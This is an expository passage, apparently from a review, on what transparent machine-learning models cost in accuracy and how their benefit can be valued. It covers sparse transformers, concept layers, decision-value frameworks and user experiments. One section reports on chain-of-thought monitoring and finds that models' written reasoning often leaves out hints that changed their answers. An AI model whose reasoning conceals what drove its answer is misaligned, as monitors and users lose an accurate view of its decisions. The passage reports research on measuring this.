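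*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by replacing the model's concept estimates with the true values, which should help a model that uses the concepts as intended. The change made three designs more accurate but sharply reduced the accuracy of a "label-free" model, which learns its concepts without human labels for each image. A doctor who corrected that model's concepts could make its predictions worse. In another test, the researchers shuffled the concept labels among the training images and retrained the models. The labels then meant nothing, so a model that still predicted well would have to be using other information. The paper's own design passed both tests, which shows that leakage is avoidable.

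Leakage also makes the loss in accuracy look too small. A leaky model can match a black box's accuracy because hidden information passes through its concept values, so a match doesn't show that the named concepts are enough for an accurate prediction.

### Weight-sparse language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text so far. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network in which "attention heads" copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make an entire transformer understandable. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, which removes connections so that each unit can affect only a few others.

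After every training step, the program kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. The number of weights it kept fell gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do the task well with every other unit switched off, meaning fixed at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers switched off only the circuit, the model did much worse at the task, so it was using those units.

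The quotation-mark circuit has 12 units and 9 connections. One early unit detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark, then copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where that value determines which mark the model writes.

Reading a circuit also let the researchers predict a mistake. To tell whether one list sits inside another, a model averaged a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets, and tests confirmed it. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Predicting the failure from the circuit before observing it is better evidence of understanding than a plausible description would be.

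The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser shrank its circuits but made it worse at predicting code. Larger models did better on both measures, but the team had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Circuit size is only a rough measure of readability. The team chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day for each.

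Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how much of a weight-sparse transformer people can explain without first choosing a task. They removed one nonzero weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A separate language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, such as "after a verb of speaking". A rule passed if it applied to no more than half of the text, if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and if restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25%.

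| Model | Weights whose rule worked on new text | Weights that passed a stricter test on ten more samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model, general text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they have the same design and training text. Sparsity made about six times as many weights explainable by the stricter test. But even in OpenAI's model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable short explanation, so nobody can yet read the whole calculation. These explanations also describe when a weight matters, not what it does.

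### A language model with named concepts

Guide Labs, an AI company, took a different approach with a model of eight billion weights, which it released in February 2026. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents it as the first inherently interpretable language model. It applies the idea of a concept bottleneck to text. An ordinary transformer reads the text and produces a list of numbers $h$, which a concept layer splits into three parts:

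$$h = k + u + \varepsilon$$

The part $k$ comes from a library of more than 33,000 named concepts, and $u$ comes from about three times as many unnamed ones that the model learned during training. The remainder is $\varepsilon$. The score for each possible next token is the sum of the three parts' contributions, so a user can see how much each concept added.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that the concepts account for about 88% of the total size of these contributions. This figure includes the unnamed concepts, so the share from concepts with readable names must be smaller. The names are also imperfect. Another language model rated how well each concept's most typical words matched its name, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

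When the researchers removed the leftover part from a smaller version of the model, its score on a test of choosing sensible endings fell from about 36% to 31%, and guessing would score 25%. They kept the leftover part because of this loss. The concept layer contains only about 4% of the weights, and nearly all the others belong to a transformer that nobody can read. Users can see which concepts contributed to a word, but not how the model selected those concepts.

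Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests. Six open models of similar size scored between 48.2% and 67.3%, averaging 57.8%, but their developers used 2 to 16 times as much computing power to train them. Part of the six-point gap may therefore come from Steerling-8B's lighter training rather than its concept layer.

To isolate the layer's effect, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without it. They conclude that it lowers performance by a small amount that stays the same as models grow. They acknowledge that the concept library held the smallest models back, since it made up about 89% of the weights in a model with 10 million weights. This effect fades in larger models, which makes performance seem to improve faster with size than it otherwise would. The comparison is still good evidence that making the last step readable lowers performance only slightly, but it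 doesn't measure the effect of making the rest of the transformer readable.

### Studying a network after training

Researchers can also train an unrestricted network and study it afterwards. Like any post-hoc explanation, this does not reduce predictive accuracy. It is difficult because a single unit in an ordinary network usually helps represent many unrelated concepts. To address this, researchers often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the units' activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then try to name the features and trace how they affect each other.

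The resulting account leaves out part of the calculation. Gao and colleagues object that such circuits look simple because they hide steps that people only partly understand. One method they mention produces circuits with thousands of units and hundreds of thousands of connections, far more than anyone can read. Another method works on commercial language models but can't fully explain why an attention head selects some tokens and not others. Madsen and colleagues add that finding information inside a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. A model might store a patient's sex without using it in a diagnosis.

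Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside the dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two at every layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers, so this is an early result. If the method works on larger models, people could keep using an efficient dense model and read a sparse one to understand it.

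### Readable reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and keeping this text readable can reduce accuracy. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, trained two models to write reasoning that others could follow. They cut the reasoning off partway, let other models finish it, and rewarded the original model when the others reached the same answer. Average accuracy on four sets of reasoning problems fell by 3.2 percentage points for one model and 2.2 for the other. When the researchers added separate training on correct answers, both models became slightly more accurate than they had been at the start. They were still less accurate than models trained for correct answers alone, by about one percentage point for the first model and one and a half for the second.

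Other results also suggest that making a model's reasoning easier to follow has modest drawbacks. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found that its models mixed languages in their reasoning, and tested a reward for using only one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a smaller model trained with this reward did about as well at mathematics as before and slightly worse at programming. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can be about as capable and easier to monitor, but it takes more computation to run.

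Readable reasoning may still leave out what determined the answer. Sivakumaran and colleagues tested this by adding a hint to each question, such as "I think the answer is Option A". When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Even after the combined training, the two models' reasoning left out the hint in about 32% and 41% of these cases. A reader would see a clear argument and not know that the hint had changed the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore treats whether reasoning is easy to follow and whether it reflects how the model reached its answer as separate properties. The model generates both the reasoning text and the answer, and the calculation behind them remains a black box.

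### From small models to frontier systems

Researchers already apply two of these approaches to frontier models, the most capable ones available. They study the networks after training, and they read the reasoning that the models write. OpenAI found that it could monitor most frontier reasoning models fairly well, though not perfectly, and that monitoring their reasoning worked much better than monitoring only their actions and answers. Large-scale training by trial and error did not seem to make the reasoning much harder to monitor.

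Weight-sparse models remain far smaller. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published a year after OpenAI's paper, still describes models as becoming hard to keep readable at tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a more recent project, used five-layer models trained on simple children's stories. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match frontier ones, and suggest building them up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

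Small models can't do harder tasks, so they can't be used to measure how much full transparency would reduce performance on those tasks. A 12-unit circuit for closing quotation marks is weak evidence about whether a readable circuit exists for diagnosing a patient from 50 pages of notes. Larger sparse models had a better balance of ability and readability, which is a reason for optimism. But Gao and colleagues also consider it possible that capable models do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture. A hospital that wants a frontier model to read patients' notes can't get a transparent version that is only slightly less accurate, so it has to choose between a black box with a partial explanation and a much less capable model.

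## Why the benefit is hard to measure, and how it can be valued

A hospital that chooses a less accurate transparent model can estimate what it gives up. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) describes a system for decisions about kidneys from deceased donors that settles 93.5% of its cases with readable rules. Its average decision cost, which weights mistakes by how serious they are, was 9.1% higher than that of the boosted ensemble XGBoost. The researchers could calculate this from records of past kidneys. Those records can't be used to measure what surgeons or patients would gain from reading the rules, because the gain depends on what people do after reading them.

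### Benefits without a common unit

In most of machine learning, a new method has to improve results on an established benchmark. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that research on explaining models has no such test. They propose judging it by whether it leads people to useful decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made.

Different people use a transparent model to make different decisions. A developer who reads a pneumonia model may fix its asthma curve, while a doctor may notice that it ignores a drug her patient takes. A regulator may confirm that it doesn't use race, and a patient may find that a bad prediction came from a wrong entry in his record. To put a single figure on the value of the model's transparency, someone would have to add up repaired faults, better treatments, completed inspections and corrected records.

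These benefits also overlap. If developers who can read a model catch 60% of its serious faults, and regulators catch 60% of the rest, together they catch 84%. Crediting each group with 60% of all faults would count more faults than exist. The organisation that chooses the model may receive few of the benefits. A lender bears the loss when a less accurate model approves people who don't repay, while the reasons for its decisions are useful mostly to the applicants it refuses.

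The benefit of seeing a model's logic depends on the reader. Orgad and colleagues note that people outside the field often lack the expertise to use its techniques. Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, compared six styles of explanation in written scenarios such as a refused loan and a medical diagnosis. No style was the easiest to understand or the most popular in every scenario, and preferences varied with the reader and the situation. A GAM with 50 curves might be very useful to a hospital with a statistician and almost useless to one without, even though its accuracy would be the same in both if their patients were alike.

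Many of the benefits arise before anyone uses the model. If reading a model leads a developer to repair the data, a later comparison on the repaired data may show no advantage for the transparent model. This could easily have happened with the New York power grid.

Disasters that were prevented are even harder to count. The pneumonia researchers never used their neural network to decide whom to admit, so nobody knows how many asthmatic patients would have died if they had. A trial could in principle measure this kind of benefit by having some hospitals build transparent models and others black boxes. Suppose a model with a harmful fault went into use at 10% of the hospitals with black boxes and 5% of those with transparent models. Detecting that difference with the usual 80% probability would take more than 400 hospitals per group. If the rates were 2% and 1%, it would take about 2,300 per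 group.

### Short models and the feeling of understanding

Because the benefit is hard to measure directly, researchers often measure something else, commonly the size of the model or explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the depth of a tree, its number of nodes or leaves, the number of rules in a rule-based system and the number of words in a written explanation. Billa and colleagues counted nonzero weights in linear models and nodes in trees because there is no agreed standard for judging how understandable a model is. They compared sizes only within each family of models, since nobody can say whether a nine-node tree is easier to follow than a linear model with nine weights.

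Size is a reasonable guide when two models are built from the same understandable inputs, but a short model can still be meaningless. In *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning*, Rowan and Doostan (2025) criticize researchers who search scientific data for equations and treat a short equation as an interpretable one. Some of these researchers first use a neural network to compress the data into a few new variables, then find a short equation that connects them. The equation may fit on one line, but nobody knows what its variables stand for. Similarly, the bail rule "detain if component 7 exceeds 0.4" would be shorter than the three-rule list for Broward County, but a defendant could do nothing with it.

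Asking people whether they understand a model is no more reliable. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people charts of artificial measurements over time and highlighted the part that a simulated AI had supposedly used to classify each one. The highlighting was fully correct for one group and overlapped with the right part by 85%, 70% or 55% for the others. After 20 practice rounds, participants predicted the AI's answers on 20 more charts. Their ratings of their own understanding matched their success only when the highlighting was fully correct. Users of a real black box can't check whether its explanations are correct, so they don't know when to trust their feeling of understanding. Some participants also predicted the AI's answers well but described the wrong pattern when asked what it was using.

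*Understanding AI from the Inside* lists measures that test performance instead. One of them, debugging utility, is how much more often people repair a model's errors when they have an explanation than when they don't. If 70 out of 100 teams repair a planted fault with an explanation and 20 out of 100 repair it without one, the debugging utility is 50 percentage points. Another measure in the review is how much better people predict a model's outputs when they have an explanation. Debugging utility is closer to what a hospital wants, because someone can predict a bad model's outputs perfectly and still follow its advice. Neither measure shows how much a repaired fault or a correct prediction is worth.

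### The value of information

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) answer that question by starting with the decision an explanation is supposed to improve. They describe a decision by its possible actions $a$, the possible states of the world $s$, a utility $u(a,s)$ that scores each action in each state, and a signal $v$, which is everything the person sees before choosing.

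In their main example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. The unknown state is whether the patient has the disease, and the signal could include an X-ray, a model's prediction and an explanation. The utilities are:

| Action | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | 1 | 0 |
| No biopsy | $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ |

Here $\epsilon$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If the chance of disease is $p$, a biopsy scores $p$ on average and doing nothing scores $\epsilon$, so the doctor should order a biopsy when $p$ is greater than $\epsilon$.

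The value of a signal is the improvement it allows for someone who uses it perfectly:

$$\Delta = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{v}\left[\max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}[u(a,s) \mid v]\right]}_{R_V} - \underbrace{\max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)]}_{R_\varnothing}$$

$R_V$ is the average score of an ideal reasoner who sees the signal and then picks the best action for each patient. $R_\varnothing$ is the best score anyone can get by treating all patients alike.

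To take invented figures, let $\epsilon$ be 0.5 and suppose 40% of patients have the disease. Ordering a biopsy for everyone scores 0.4 and ordering none scores 0.5, so $R_\varnothing$ is 0.5. Now suppose an X-ray divides patients into two equal groups, with risks of 70% and 10%. An ideal reasoner orders biopsies only for the first group and scores

$$0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.6.$$

The X-ray is therefore worth 0.1 per patient. If the two groups had risks of 45% and 35%, it would be worth nothing, because the best action would be the same for both.

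Guo and colleagues define three values. The theoretic value is the gain from making perfect use of everything known about each case, compared with treating all cases alike. The human-complementary value leaves out information people already use. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, reason that any information people use should show up in their decisions, and give the example of a person deciding whether to take an umbrella. If she already takes one whenever the sky is cloudy, telling her about the clouds adds nothing, though telling her the temperature might. The behavioural value is the measured change in people's average score when they receive the explanation.

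Suppose that, out of 1,000 patients, a doctor recognises 300 of the 500 at high risk and orders biopsies only for them. Her average score is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.56. With an explanation, she recognises 50 more, which raises her average score to 0.57.

| Value | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | ideal use of the X-ray, minus treating all patients alike | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Human-complementary | ideal use of the X-ray, minus ideal use of the doctor's own decisions | 0.60 − 0.56 = 0.04 |
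| Behavioural | doctor with the explanation, minus doctor without it | 0.57 − 0.56 = 0.01 |

The explanation achieved 0.01 of the 0.04 that was still available, so a better explanation, or better training, could do more. Someone who saw only the 0.01 might conclude that the task left little to gain.

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to real chest X-rays and hospital records, with $\epsilon$ set to 0.5. The disease was a heart problem, which they identified from blood tests. They found a theoretic value of about 0.12, roughly 25% of the baseline score. For 1,000 patients, this gain equals 240 more correct biopsies with no extra needless ones.

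The 0.12 is the possible gain from reading the X-rays perfectly, and it would be the same for any explanation. The researchers tested four kinds of explanation, two that score the parts of an image and two that show similar patients. Each was worth much less on its own, so most of the possible gain would have to come from an explanation helping doctors extract more information from the X-ray itself. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which implies that the human decisions contained almost no useful information about the blood tests. But the researchers derived those decisions by applying a fixed rule to radiologists' written reports, not from decisions doctors had made, so the lack of information may be due more to the rule than to the doctors.

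The result also depends on the utilities. In this example, leaving a disease undetected scores 0.5, the same as sparing a healthy patient a biopsy. Most hospitals would score these outcomes differently. Guo and colleagues chose 0.5 only for demonstration. They suggest handling disagreement about the scores by repeating the calculation for every level of risk at which a doctor might switch from one action to the other, then reporting the lowest value.

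Calculating the value from complex data such as X-rays requires care, because no two images are identical and a reasoner that had memorised the outcome for each one would appear to predict perfectly. The researchers therefore grouped similar images and checked that the ideal reasoner did about as well on new cases as on those it had learned from.

### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation

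Guo and colleagues also prove that explanations of this kind are worthless to an ideal reasoner. Suppose a doctor has a patient's X-ray, a model's prediction of an 80% risk and a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction. A program made the heat map from the X-ray and the prediction. If the doctor were an ideal reasoner who knew the program, she could draw the map herself, so receiving it couldn't change her mind.

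In symbols, if the explanation $z$ is a fixed function of the inputs $x$ and the prediction $\hat{y}$, then

$$p(s \mid x, \hat{y}, z) = p(s \mid x, \hat{y}).$$

The probabilities of disease are the same with and without the explanation, so the best action and its expected score are the same too. The published proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, under which a signal can't be worth more than another that it can be derived from. Here the signals $(x, \hat{y})$ and $(x, \hat{y}, z)$ can each be derived from the other, because a reasoner can calculate $z$ from $x$ and $\hat{y}$, or ignore $z$ when given all three. The same argument applies to the prediction itself when the person has all the model's inputs.

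The proof applies to a transparent model as well, since the points that each input adds to a score follow from the inputs. But it assumes that the person can see those inputs. A judge who receives only a defendant's COMPAS score, without the questionnaire answers, could learn something new from an explanation that mentioned the defendant's age and prior offences.

If the person does see the inputs, an explanation can help only by making up for human limits, and Guo and colleagues describe two. Some people can't extract all the information in an X-ray, and an explanation helps them if it is easier to read than the image. Others have the right beliefs but choose badly, perhaps because they are short of time, and an explanation may help them judge whether to accept the prediction. Someone who knows nothing about the subject gets neither kind of help, because they can't tell a sensible explanation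 from a foolish one. They benefit only if the explanation directly gives something like the chance that the prediction is correct.

Human limits can also turn useful information into a disadvantage. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, divide the effect of an AI's advice into two parts:

$$\text{realised benefit} = \text{value beyond what the person knows} - \text{behavioural penalty}$$

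The penalty is what people lose by using the advice badly. Amin and colleagues focus on the mistake of treating the AI's advice as separate evidence when it rests partly on facts the person has already considered. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease and a positive blood test is four times as likely in those who have it. A positive test raises the chance of disease to 31%. An AI that relies on the same test also gives 31%, which adds no new information for the doctor. If she counts it as separate evidence, she will put the chance at 64% and may start a treatment the patient probably doesn't need.

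A transparent model could reduce this penalty without giving the doctor any new information about the patient. If she can see that the score already includes points for the blood test, she has a reason not to count the test again. But to choose between models, a hospital would still need to know how well its doctors decide with each one, because making this mistake less often has to make up for the transparent model's weaker predictions.

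### When the model itself is in doubt

The ideal reasoner in the proof knows how often disease occurs with each combination of inputs and predictions, so she already knows where the model is wrong. The pneumonia researchers didn't know this. The unknown state in their decision was whether the model was safe to use, rather than whether a particular patient would die, and their possible actions were to use the model, repair it or reject it.

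In this set-up an explanation can help even an ideal reasoner. Suppose a hospital has bought one of two models and doesn't know which. Both predict an 8% risk for a patient with asthma. The sound model bases this figure on her age and blood pressure, while the faulty one subtracts points for asthma. The inputs and the prediction are the same for both models, but the hospital can use the explanation to tell which one it has. The proof doesn't apply here because the explanation depends on the model as well as on the inputs and the prediction.

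Guo and colleagues applied a similar set-up to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. They trained one small language model on toxic internet comments and another on harmless ones. In each test, an auditor saw a text and one model's continuation of it, and had to say whether that model was trained on toxic comments. The explanations described the one to five most important features that a sparse autoencoder had found in the model's activity.

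The theoretical value rose until the auditor saw three features, then levelled off because those three contained nearly all the useful information. The auditor's accuracy rose by only two percentage points with three features and four with five, so the auditor was using little of that information. The auditor was a language model standing in for a person, so the experiment demonstrates the method but doesn't measure how much such explanations help people.

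*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) measures the value of explanations by how much testing they save. Suppose an auditor suspects that a lender's secret model uses a score for the applicant's postcode, which can indicate race. The auditor can submit pairs of invented applicants who differ only in that score and check whether the decisions differ. If the score changes the decision for one pair in 1,000, the auditor needs about 3,000 random pairs to have a 95% chance of finding such a pair.

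If the model is linear, a single query is enough to tell whether it uses the postcode score, provided the lender's explanation describes the most similar applicant who would have got the opposite decision. The smallest change that reverses a linear model's decision alters every input in proportion to its weight. If the two applicants have the same postcode score, its weight is therefore zero and the model doesn't use it. Other explanations help less. An anchor, which describes a range of similar applicants who would get the same decision, may add nothing in the worst case, although typical anchors saved many queries in the researchers' tests.

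If the lender published the linear model, the auditor could read the weight without any queries. The auditor also wouldn't have to rely on the lender's explanations, which these calculations assume are true. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, prove that outsiders may need an enormous number of queries to check whether such explanations are true when a model has many inputs. Someone would still have to confirm that the lender uses the model it published, but any applicant could start by recalculating her own result.

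Both studies involve a fault that somebody already suspected. The pneumonia researchers hadn't thought of asthma until they saw the rule, so they couldn't have listed it among the possible states or given it a probability. A calculation that includes only suspected faults leaves out one of the best reasons for reading a model, which is to find faults nobody suspected. An analyst can instead estimate the chance that the model has some serious hidden fault, without saying which.

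### A break-even calculation

Governments often have to decide without knowing what a benefit is worth. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs' *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a guide for American government agencies, recommends asking how large the unknown benefit would have to be to justify the known cost. If a rule to protect rivers costs 105 million dollars a year, officials need to decide only whether cleaner rivers are worth at least that much.

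*The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) discusses an American rule that requires rear-view cameras in new cars. The government expected the rule to cost $546 million to $620 million and to bring measurable benefits of $265 million to $396 million. Sunstein puts the shortfall at $200 million or more on most reasonable assumptions. The government adopted the rule anyway, partly because many of the people hit by reversing cars are small children whose own parents are driving. Anyone who agrees with that decision must value such considerations at no less than the shortfall.

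The same method works for transparency. In the following example, every figure is invented for illustration. A transparent model makes 100 more errors in 10,000 cases than a black box. There is a 10% chance that a model built from these data has a serious hidden fault. Being able to read the model raises the chance of preventing the fault's harm by 50 percentage points, for example from 20% to 70%. Transparency pays if

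$$0.10 \times 0.50 \times H > 100$$

where $H$ is the harm the fault would do over the same 10,000 cases, measured in ordinary errors. The break-even point is 2,000 errors. The answer depends heavily on how likely a fault is:

| Chance of a hidden fault | Harm above which transparency pays |
|---|---|
| 2% | 10,000 errors |
| 10% | 2,000 errors |
| 20% | 1,000 errors |

A fault that causes 2,000 errors in 10,000 cases is very large. Suppose one pneumonia patient in ten has asthma and a faulty model sends all of them home. That is 1,000 wrong decisions, half the break-even point. But sending home a patient who then dies is far worse than admitting one who didn't need it. If each of these decisions is as bad as three ordinary errors, the harm equals 3,000 ordinary errors, and the transparent model is the better choice. If the chance of a fault is 2%, the fault would have to make every decision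 wrong, or do much more damage per decision than an ordinary error, for the transparent model to break even.

The 50 points matter just as much. They are the advantage of reading the transparent model over whatever a hospital would do with a black box, and they are the debugging utility described earlier, provided that fixing a fault prevents its harm. If better audits raised the black box's chance of a timely repair from 20% to 60%, the advantage would fall to 10 points and the break-even point would rise to 10,000 errors. Regular checks after the model goes into service also reduce the advantage. If they expose the fault after 1,000 cases instead of 10,000, they prevent about nine tenths of its harm, while the transparent model's extra errors continue.

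Transparency is much easier to justify when the loss in accuracy is smaller. On one of the collections of tables that Eisenberg and colleagues tested, a GAM made 10 more errors in 10,000 cases than the boosted ensemble CatBoost and 150 more than the foundation model TabICLv2. With a 10% chance of a fault and a 50-point advantage, the break-even point would be 200 errors against CatBoost and 3,000 against TabICLv2.

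Nobody has reliable figures for most of these quantities, but a hospital may not need them. Sunstein suggests looking for upper and lower limits. If experts put the chance of a fault between 2% and 20%, transparency is worthwhile if the fault would cause more than 10,000 errors, and not if it would cause fewer than 1,000. Between those limits, the hospital needs better estimates. It could, for example, plant faults in some models and count how many its staff find.

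### What the sum leaves out

This calculation covers only one benefit of transparency, the prevention of hidden faults. It leaves out any improvement in doctors' decisions when the model is sound, and any benefit to people who use a visible formula to correct their records. It also leaves out some drawbacks. Transparent models can take longer to build, and people may game a formula they can see. A doctor who reads a curve may mistake a correct pattern for a fault and change it, which makes the model worse.

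The sum also doesn't show who bears the errors. The 100 extra mistakes might fall on all kinds of patients, while the hidden fault would have harmed only people with asthma. A hospital could reasonably accept more errors in total to keep one group from suffering most of them. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs tells agencies to report such effects separately instead of combining them into a total. It also recommends counting the people who benefit, even if nobody can put a price on the benefit. For example, a court could report how many defendants used a readable score to challenge a mistake.

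Some values may not belong in a cost-benefit calculation. Sunstein gives the example of people in wheelchairs who would pay 200 dollars a year to be able to use public bathrooms without help. That figure may be a poor measure of how much access improves their lives, and disability law doesn't make their rights depend on what they would pay. Others object that dignity is a different kind of good from money, so no amount of money is equivalent to it. The same objections apply to a defendant's claim to see the reason for his detention, especially if transparency is good in itself.

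Sunstein replies that officials can't avoid giving dignity some value, because every decision implies one. Suppose a court adopts the transparent model solely so that defendants can read the reasons for their scores, and accepts 100 more errors in 10,000 cases, or one more wrong prediction for every 100 defendants. A court that keeps the black box implicitly values those 100 readable reasons less than one correct prediction.

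## What experiments show about people who can see a model's logic

The behavioural value of a transparent model is the change in people's decisions when they can see its logic, and experiments can measure it. Researchers have studied whether people can predict the model's output, whether they make better decisions with its help, and whether they find its faults. Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the others.

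### One price model shown in four ways

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports a well-known set of experiments with 3,800 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. The participants, who needed no expertise, estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear model. They could see eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and distance from the subway.

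The researchers varied only the presentation of the model. Some people saw its formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either all eight facts or just two, in which case the formula was

$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

in dollars. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models gave the same prediction after rounding, with one exception. Nearly all the advice was therefore identical, so differences in behaviour had to come from what people could see of the model.

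The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom got no model. All participants practised on ten apartments, learning the true price after each, and then moved on to twelve new ones. For each new apartment, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

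People who saw the two-input formula were much better than the others at guessing the model's predictions. The published test statistics imply a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, which would put a typical person in this group ahead of roughly four in five of the others. But people who saw the eight-input formula made the worst guesses of any group, including those who saw no formula. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, gave the same results.

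### Models for schools and houses

Bell and colleagues tested people whose jobs were closer to the decisions. They recruited 168 school staff and 168 real estate workers, and each spent about ten minutes on models for their own field. The school models predicted which pupils would fail. The housing models predicted which homes would sell for at least $645,000, so that a tax office could decide which to inspect.

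Each participant worked with one transparent model, either a decision tree or a linear formula, and one black box, a random forest. Some also got a SHAP chart, a post-hoc explanation that shows how much each input contributed to a particular prediction by the black box. For each model, participants predicted how it would classify one pupil or house, then named the input they thought had the most influence on the model's predictions overall.

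Bell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between transparent models and black boxes on either task, in either field. People rated the transparent models as more confusing. Of the 76 people who saw the decision tree for housing, no more than 30 agreed on the most important input, whereas 71 of the 84 who saw the linear formula named the same one. The researchers noticed that people often picked the question at the top of the tree, whether or not it mattered most.

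This is weak evidence that black boxes are just as easy to understand. Even people with the black box saw how important each input was to the model overall, which nearly gave them the answer to the second task. Each person did each task only once per kind of model, so the study could easily have missed a difference of a few percentage points. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that some people misread the second task and named the input that mattered most for the pupil or house in front of them.

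The models' overall accuracy was nearly the same. Precision among the top-ranked 25% differed only in the housing data, where XGBoost, a boosted ensemble, reached 85% and the best transparent model reached 78%. In the school data, both reached 77%.

Even the housing gap may be smaller than it looks. If two models each pick a quarter of the same houses, the share of expensive houses each one finds is proportional to the share of its picks that are correct. But XGBoost found 77% of the expensive houses in its top quarter, only three points more than the best transparent models. Participants also never saw XGBoost. They worked with a random forest that had a precision of 78%, the same as the decision tree, so the study didn't test whether people could understand the black box that predicted better.

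### Using good advice

The apartment experiments required participants to make a decision, which neither of Bell and colleagues' tasks did. On the ten ordinary apartments in the test, participants would have done better on average by copying the model's predictions. People who saw the two-input formula stayed no closer to those predictions than people who saw only the output of the eight-input model. The difference was about 0.06 standard deviations, well within what chance could produce.

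People who saw a model's predictions made smaller errors than people who had no model, by about one standard deviation. Seeing the short formula added no clear benefit, and people who saw the long one made somewhat larger errors than the other groups with a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed this last pattern only after the experiment, though it appeared again in the second one. They suggest that the long formula's negative weight for the total number of rooms may have put people off. The weight was negative because bedrooms and bathrooms already had weights of their own, but people could have mistaken it for an error.

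A third experiment, with 1,000 people, measured how far the model changed their minds. Participants estimated all twelve prices before they heard of any model, then saw its predictions and revised their estimates. The researchers calculated the "weight of advice",

$$\frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

where $u_1$ is the first estimate, $u_2$ the revised one and $m$ the model's prediction. Someone who moves from 800,000 dollars to 900,000 after seeing a prediction of one million has a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the short visible formula and the eight-input black box. It also made no significant difference whether the researchers described the black box as a model or as a human expert.

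In a pilot for this experiment, people who saw the short formula began to give first estimates close to the model's prediction before they had seen that prediction, apparently because they had learned the formula from earlier apartments. Learning a short rule could help a field worker who has no computer, but someone who learns a faulty rule will repeat its errors.

Most other research on this question is about explanations in general, not transparent models specifically. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, which Guo and colleagues mistakenly describe as 370 studies. Each effect size is the difference between two average results divided by the standard deviation, and one experiment can supply several.

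People with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 on this scale, but worse by 0.23 than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Giving people an explanation made no significant difference to either result.

An experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues cite shows what an explanation would have to achieve:

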